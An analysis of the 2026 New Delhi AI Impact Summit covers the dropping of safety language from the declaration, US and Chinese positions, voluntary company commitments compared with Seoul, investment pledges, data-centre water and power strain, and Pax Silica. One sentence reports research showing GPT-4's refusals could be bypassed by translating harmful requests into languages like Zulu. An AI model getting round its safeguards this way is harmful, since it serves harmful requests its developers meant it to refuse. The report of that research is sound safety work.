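Singh and colleagues counted how often the declarations from the four summits refer to AI safety. The other rows below show counts of single words in the same declarations, excluding their titles. Those counts use the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Canadian copy of the Paris statement, and the Indian foreign ministry's text of the 2026 declaration.

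| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to AI safety | 15 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| "frontier" | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "inclusive" | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| "human rights" | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Word counts are a crude measure, and the New Delhi text is shorter than the Bletchley one, but a drop from 15 to zero is hard to explain by length. The words "risk" and "governance" are also absent. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out that the text does not mention frontier AI. That omission had already occurred in Paris, where India was co-chair, but the omission of safety and human rights was new.

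The absence of "inclusive" is odd, because Indian officials used the idea constantly. Singh and colleagues even describe the declaration as centred on "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical AI governance", though only "voluntary" and "AI" appear in its text. The declaration does express the idea of inclusion in other words, such as the hope that AI can "uplift all sections of society". It does not refer to human rights in any wording, although India had accepted them as a basis for AI policy when it joined GPAI in 2020 and again in the GPAI 2023 declaration.

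### Whether the summits lost their purpose

Transformer, a publication about AI politics, argued before the summit that the series had strayed from its purpose. The first two summits had focused on the most serious dangers of advanced AI, and companies had made specific promises about testing at Seoul. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, which organises international discussions on AI safety, feared that seven working groups would dilute that effort. Abhishek Singh replied that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that the worst had not happened in two years.

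This is a weak reply, because the danger under discussion comes from models that do not exist yet. A week earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their newest models, according to Transformer. IAPS reported that Altman suggested in New Delhi that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away. Hassabis thought AI could match human abilities in general within five years.

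Defenders of the declaration answer that the text still covers safety under another name. Singh and colleagues see a shift towards "secure and trusted AI", and Brookings points to the sentence that calls secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational" to building trust. Security and safety do overlap, since a model that attackers can easily manipulate is also unsafe. But a model that resists every attacker can still cause harm through its own faults, or help a paying customer build a weapon. Governments named such dangers at Bletchley, including misuse in biotechnology and the loss of human control. In New Delhi, the only danger from AI systems they named was the strain on energy, infrastructure and natural resources, and they agreed only that understanding "the potential security aspects" remained important.

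The working group on this subject, co-chaired by Brazil and Japan, was called Safe and Trusted AI, while the pillar in the declaration is called Secure and Trusted AI. Before the summit, the organisers promised Transformer that the group would produce a "global governance framework for AI". The declaration contains nothing by that name and mentions only the Trusted AI Commons and a "voluntary guidance note".

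A better defence is that the earlier summits had neglected most of the world. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not made enough room for expertise and realities in the Global South. Governments in poorer countries also tend to worry more about access to AI than about catastrophe, so a series of summits that ignored access would hardly have represented the world.

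Adams, however, wanted developing countries to have a place in safety work, and at the summit she and her partners launched a research network on AI safety for that purpose. Her complaint is a reason to broaden safety work rather than leave it out of the declaration. Countries had also treated safety and development as compatible at earlier summits. At Bletchley they welcomed "development-orientated approaches", and at Seoul they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals".

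Broad participation may still conflict in practice with talks on national security. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School asked why an AI superpower would discuss national security with countries that are far behind in the technology. She and her co-authors had proposed a small track on advanced AI for the leading countries and companies, and a broad track on public benefits. The New Delhi summit resembled the broad track, and the summit series no longer has a small one.

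The AI Now Institute thought even the early summit declarations covered a narrow set of future risks and did not adequately address harm to workers, competition and children. On this view, returning to the Bletchley agenda would fix little, because companies could keep ignoring voluntary promises.

### Why the United States signed

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation. Senior officials from the State and Commerce departments accompanied him, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He spoke on 20 February, while delegates were still waiting for the leaders' statement, AFP reported in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

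In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that rules for AI had to be local because people's needs differ, and that central control would slow adoption. He accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", and said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He did favour national legislation and sector-specific rules for the United States, partly because people will not use AI they do not trust.

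The next day the United States was among the declared signatories. Brookings took the signature as a possible sign that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new institutions. The declaration's content must have mattered as well as its non-binding status, because the same administration refused to sign the Paris statement, which was not binding either.

The differences between the two texts closely match Kratsios's objections. In Paris, signatories reaffirmed their commitment to the UN dialogue and wrote about human rights, gender equality and avoiding market concentration. None of this is in the New Delhi text, which instead mentions national sovereignty, "industry-led voluntary measures" and the promise of "wide-scale adoption". Kratsios dismissed concern with climate and equity as "ideological", although the New Delhi text kept the paragraph on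 energy efficiency. The match does not prove that American negotiators had the words removed. Russia and Iran also signed in New Delhi but not in Paris, and neither is likely to have objected to losing the human rights language. China probably did not insist on the change, since it had accepted that language at both Bletchley and Paris.

Britain's signature is more puzzling, because Britain had found the Paris statement too vague on global governance, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention governance.

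The United States also had a commercial reason to support wider access. Kratsios said that AI sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's own people, and that no country could realistically build everything itself. He offered American chips, models and data centres, which buyers would control within their borders. Several American agencies and a new World Bank fund would run programmes to help buyers finance their purchases. A Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, the US volunteer service, would help put AI into public services. A National Champions Initiative would include partner countries' own companies in the American package.

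India and France meant something else by sovereignty. IAPS found that India stressed building its own capability, while France wanted independence from concentrated technological power. Macron praised India for developing small models that run on smartphones. The declaration's signatories wanted better access to AI resources and respect for national sovereignty, but they did not say who should own the resources, so an American exporter and an Indian minister could both accept the text.

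### China's smaller presence

China sent Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology. His delegation was smaller and made fewer speeches and announcements than the one in Paris, where China had launched an association for AI safety and development. IAPS suggested the Chinese New Year holiday as one reason. According to earlier reports, China meant to observe and learn without dominating the discussion.

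Chen called for deeper cooperation on global AI governance and praised open-source models. He promoted the World AI Conference in Shanghai but did not mention the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed at that conference the year before. Chinese commentators saw the summit as significant for India but not much of a threat to China, citing India's energy constraints, underdeveloped regulation and shortage of top AI specialists. They also used the Unitree robot dog to support this view.

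China endorsed the declaration even though it leaves out the global governance that Chen had come to support. China gave up little, because signatories did not rule out other forums and described their cooperation as complementing "existing international and other initiatives". It can still pursue governance at the UN or in Shanghai. The paragraphs on affordable access and open-source AI also suit China, whose premier, Li Qiang, has presented AI as a public good for developing countries.

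## Company commitments, shared projects and follow-up, February–December 2026

The AI Impact Summit produced three voluntary schemes for sharing AI resources and experience, two promises from AI companies, and investment pledges far larger than the Indian government's own spending on AI. India also joined an American technology alliance during the summit, which may have been its most consequential decision of the week.

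### The Charter and the two Commons

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI comes closest to what India had sought at GPAI in 2023. Endorsers agree to promote access to basic AI resources, support innovation that suits local needs and strengthen their AI ecosystems, according to Singh and colleagues. Twenty-five countries and international organisations endorsed it, fewer than a third of the number that endorsed the AI Impact declaration.

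The Charter does not require governments to share spare processors or take any other action, so its results are hard to identify. If an endorser opens a dataset to foreign researchers, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it would have done so without the Charter.

The Global AI Impact Commons is a more tangible project, an online collection of AI projects that have already helped particular groups, such as farmers, students or patients. The summit's working group on economic growth and social good produced it with Carnegie India as a partner and contributor, so Singh and colleagues were partly assessing their own institution's work. They hope it will help projects get out of "pilot purgatory", where a trial succeeds but nobody extends it.

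Each entry follows a standard format. It lists the project's results, how its developers measured them, the partners involved, and the money, technology and staff that a rollout needs. The entry on Adalat AI, a tool that transcribes hearings in Indian courts, shows how this is meant to work:

1. A court official abroad looks up a familiar problem, such as a backlog of cases, and finds what the tool achieved in India.
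2. The official checks whether the conditions match. The entry attributes the tool's success partly to a common-law tradition that India shares with many African countries.
3. The official compares the resources required with the court's own. Adalat AI needs relatively little, which makes it easier to copy.
4. The court runs a pilot, as some in Africa were doing by April 2026.

A pilot is still necessary, because a transcription tool that works in Hindi or Indian English may work poorly with other languages and accents. The African pilots are also weak evidence that the Commons helped, since Adalat AI could have found those partners without it.

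Singh and colleagues had two main doubts about the Commons. In April they wrote that it still needed a permanent institution and stable funding to check new submissions and update old entries. They also wanted it to include failures, meaning projects that missed their goals, harmed users or closed. Leaving out failures seems more serious to me than outdated entries, because it affects how far anyone can trust the entries that are there. If ten courts tried a tool and nine gave it up, a collection of successes would show only the one that kept it.

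The working group on Safe and Trusted AI first proposed the Trusted AI Commons as an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository to help countries in the Global South test, evaluate and deploy AI systems. The version in the declaration offers tools, benchmarks and best practices for secure development, according to BABL AI's *New Delhi Declaration Unites 89 Countries Behind Global Vision*. The new name matches the removal of "safety" from the declaration, but the two descriptions of the commons overlap a good deal.

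Such a collection could help a government that buys AI systems but has no institute to test them. It was still unfinished in February, and it will be harder to maintain than the case studies, because a benchmark stops being useful once new models all pass it or have been trained on its answers.

### What the companies promised

Thirteen developers, including Amazon, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The telecomlive article *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI as signatories.

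Under the first commitment, companies will publish statistics on how people use their AI systems. They will anonymize the data, combine it and sort it into categories, and can either publish it themselves or contribute it to an international project. Governments could then see, for example, which occupations use AI most, and plan training accordingly. The deadline is the next summit, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026).

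That summit takes place in Geneva in 2027, so no company had missed the deadline by December 2026. Some had published this kind of data before they promised to. Anthropic launched its Economic Index, which sorts conversations with its model Claude by task and occupation, in February 2025, and OpenAI released a study of how people use ChatGPT that September. The commitment mostly requires these two companies to continue publishing. It could lead companies that have kept such data private to release more, though one broad table of statistics would probably satisfy the wording.

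The second commitment is to test AI systems in more languages and cultural settings, and to work with local organisations on tests for languages that developers have neglected. Each company chooses the languages, benchmarks and models. This fits India's needs, since a farmer who speaks only Bhojpuri gains little from a model that performs well in English. Testing in more languages could also help with safety. Researchers at Brown University showed in 2023 that users could get past GPT-4's refusals by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. But the companies promised to look at quality and usefulness, not to test whether their safeguards work in every language.

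### Comparison with Seoul

The companies had accepted much tougher terms at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to assess severe risks throughout a model's life and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at launch | 16 | 13 |
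| Subject | Severe risks from frontier AI | Economic use of AI and performance across languages |
| What companies must publish | A safety framework with risk thresholds | Usage statistics |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | Geneva summit, 2027 |
| When a company must hold back a model | When it cannot keep risks below its threshold | Never |

IAPS called the New Delhi commitments a retreat from those made in Seoul, but found that the Seoul commitments had achieved little in practice. A year after the deadline, several signatories had not published a framework, and companies varied in how far they accepted outside evaluation.

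*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies. Ten of them were among the sixteen companies that the UK government named in Seoul. The other six Seoul companies are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai in China. Some of these six may have published policies since the list was compiled. Publication is also little evidence that a company's thresholds are strict or that the company respects them.

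The Seoul commitments had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies before the summit, the other seven companies published theirs afterwards, and critics can now hold all ten to what they wrote. The commitments also let outsiders identify the companies that failed to meet them. The New Delhi approach may be more realistic, because companies are more likely to keep small promises, but signatories decide so much of what they must do that outsiders will struggle to show they have fallen short.

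The New Delhi commitments did not cancel the earlier Seoul commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both and have published frameworks. Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI were not among the original Seoul signatories, and India did not ask them for anything similar in February. This matters little while their models are well behind the frontier, but it would matter more if the IndiaAI Mission helped them catch up.

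### The investment pledges

The Indian government counted more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges and another $20 billion for venture investment in advanced technology. Reliance's $110 billion and Adani's $100 billion make up about four-fifths of the infrastructure total. Spread evenly, Reliance's pledge comes to nearly $16 billion a year for seven years, and Adani's to about $10 billion a year until 2035. By comparison, the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget averages $250 million a year.

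None of these figures measures money spent. Even a company on schedule would have spent only a small part of its pledge by December 2026, and a board can change a ten-year plan when demand or interest rates change. Some of the investment was also not new. Singh and colleagues include Google's $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam among the announcements, but Google had announced it in October 2025. They also mention a partnership between Tata Consultancy Services and OpenAI to build a one-gigawatt data centre.

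India had about 1.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025, four times as much as in 2020, and forecasters expect 9 gigawatts by 2030. Singh and colleagues put the cost of development in India at $7 per watt, so the extra 7.5 gigawatts would cost about $53 billion. The rest of the $250 billion would have to go on chips, power stations and post-2030 construction, or companies might never spend it.

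India announced a target of 100,000 GPUs for public computing by the end of 2026. Even if suppliers provided every GPU sought in the October bidding round, the public scheme would have fewer than half that number.

### Water and electricity

Data centres are cheap to build in India, and the 2026–27 budget added a long tax holiday for cloud providers that use them. But most are in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai, which are all short of water. NITI Aayog estimated in 2019 that nearly 600 million Indians faced high to extreme water stress, and expected demand to reach twice the available supply by 2030.

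Estimates of water use by India's data centres vary widely. Singh and colleagues put consumption at 150 billion litres in 2025 and 358 billion in 2030, but they also estimate annual use at 25.5 million litres per megawatt. Multiplying that rate by India's data centre capacity gives only about 38 billion litres for 2025 and 230 billion for 2030. The higher totals may include water used by the power stations that supply the data centres. Both sets of estimates show consumption more than doubling in five years, and much of the increase could fall on cities that already struggle to supply households with water.

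Data centres now use less than 1% of India's electricity and may use about 3% by 2030. That is manageable nationally but harder to manage locally, because one large site can need nearly a gigawatt and its own high-voltage substation. India's grid also loses more than 16% of the electricity it carries, compared with a global average of 6–8%. Operators already run diesel generators when the grid fails. If they build more of their own power supply, they raise emissions and leave other customers to pay for the grid.

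India has few rules to prevent this. Developers do not need a full environmental impact assessment for a data centre, and the IT ministry's 2023 energy-efficiency standards are only advisory. State governments compete for projects with cheap land, subsidies and lower electricity tariffs, and rarely ask for much in return. In its 2026 Economic Survey, the central government warned of "severe stress" on grids and groundwater. Yet at the summit India accepted only voluntary principles on efficient AI, which encourage developers to measure their energy and water use.

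A country short of water could still accept data centres by directing them to places with spare water and power, or by requiring recycled water and efficient cooling. These conditions are much easier to impose before construction than afterwards, so the next few years matter more than 2035.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to build a coalition that could compete with China in AI supply chains, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). These supply chains run from minerals and chips to data centres and energy. India was not an original member but joined during the New Delhi summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described this as a sign of warmer relations with Washington after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil.

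Pax Silica grew quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 20 countries and the EU as members in June, when 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity. The group's members included Argentina, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and the Philippines as well as rich countries, but no African countries.

On 15 November, India signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), the countries agreed to treat economic security as a basis of national security and to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure together. The technology includes software, materials and knowledge that hostile actors could use for military or economic advantage, and the infrastructure includes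 energy, communications and ports.

Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) linked the agreement to competition with China, but the signatories did not name China or publish a list of banned suppliers. They planned working groups on subjects including innovation policy, AI adoption and supply chains. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) pointed out that India received no promise of investment and no automatic access to controlled technology.

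The US State Department described the agreement as protecting the supply chains of an emerging "Super Intelligence" era. Its concern was who would control the technology, not whether it would be safe. India joined the agreement nine months after hosting the February summit, whose declaration did not mention frontier AI.

### The UN and BRICS

India also took part in forums where the United States had less influence or none. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Kratsios had attacked in New Delhi, was due to meet in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly created it for all countries to discuss AI, with no power to make binding rules. Guterres had told the New Delhi summit that a small group of countries or private interests must not decide AI's future. IAPS doubted that UN bodies could keep pace with the technology.

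India's position on the UN process is unclear from the texts it has backed. It endorsed the Paris statement, which supported the UN dialogue, and then the AI Impact declaration, which did not mention it. In September 2026 it hosted the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. Leaders at the summit committed to carrying out their 2025 statement on the global governance of AI, which gave the UN the central role.

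The BRICS leaders also called for better access to AI resources, trustworthy technology and cooperation to reduce risks, according to webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). They wanted fair payment for people whose work companies use to train AI, and warned that AI models can misrepresent cultures that appear too rarely in their data. They congratulated India on the February summit and acknowledged China's AI conference in Shanghai.

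India hosted meetings that produced two declarations in seven months. February's left out governance and risk, while September's covered both. The simplest explanation is that the February text needed American agreement and the September text did not. India seems willing to endorse global governance when its partners want it, but did not insist on it when doing so might have led the United States not to sign.

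### Can India belong to Pax Silica and speak for the Global South?

Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* that the United States must make "American-led systems" the "global default". Many developing countries would rather choose between suppliers. *BRICS and the paradox of strategic autonomy* (Ilangamuwa, 2026) noted that China's president, Xi Jinping, offered BRICS members cooperation on open-source AI and technical training. A free Chinese model may be the cheapest way for a poor country to get the access that India says everyone should have.

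Modi told the same BRICS summit that the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" could hold back shared progress (Dash, 2026, *BRICS Summit 2026*). He could have meant Chinese limits on mineral exports or American limits on chips. India is exposed to both, which gives it a practical reason to join Pax Silica. India cannot yet make advanced AI chips, so it will have little computing power to share if it cannot buy them.

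There is also a diplomatic case for belonging to both groups. Pant (2026) argued in *Balancing The BRICS* that India should keep BRICS as a platform for the Global South and prevent it from becoming an anti-Western bloc. A member with close ties to Washington is well placed to do that. The United Arab Emirates, another BRICS member, also signed the San Francisco Declaration.

I do not think membership conflicts with India's claim so far, because nothing the signatories have published requires India to deny technology to a developing country. That could change when the working groups decide which technology counts as sensitive and whom to keep it from. Russia, China and Iran are all in BRICS, and India would have to choose if Washington asked it to restrict cooperation with them on AI. A less dramatic problem is that India has already joined working groups with rich countries to secure its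 own supplies, while offering poorer ones mainly a voluntary charter and shared examples.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva. Singh and colleagues suggested that Switzerland use it to define what "secure" and "trustworthy" AI should mean in practice. They also proposed discussing an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, that would independently audit AI models. Developing countries and startups could then use tests that only large companies and a few state institutes can now afford.

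This idea would combine India's concern with access and the earlier summits' concern with safety, and it would give the Trusted AI Commons an obvious host. It would also need money and access to companies' models, neither of which governments secured in New Delhi. The US government might accept an audit body that only offered its services, but it would almost certainly reject one that could block a model's release.
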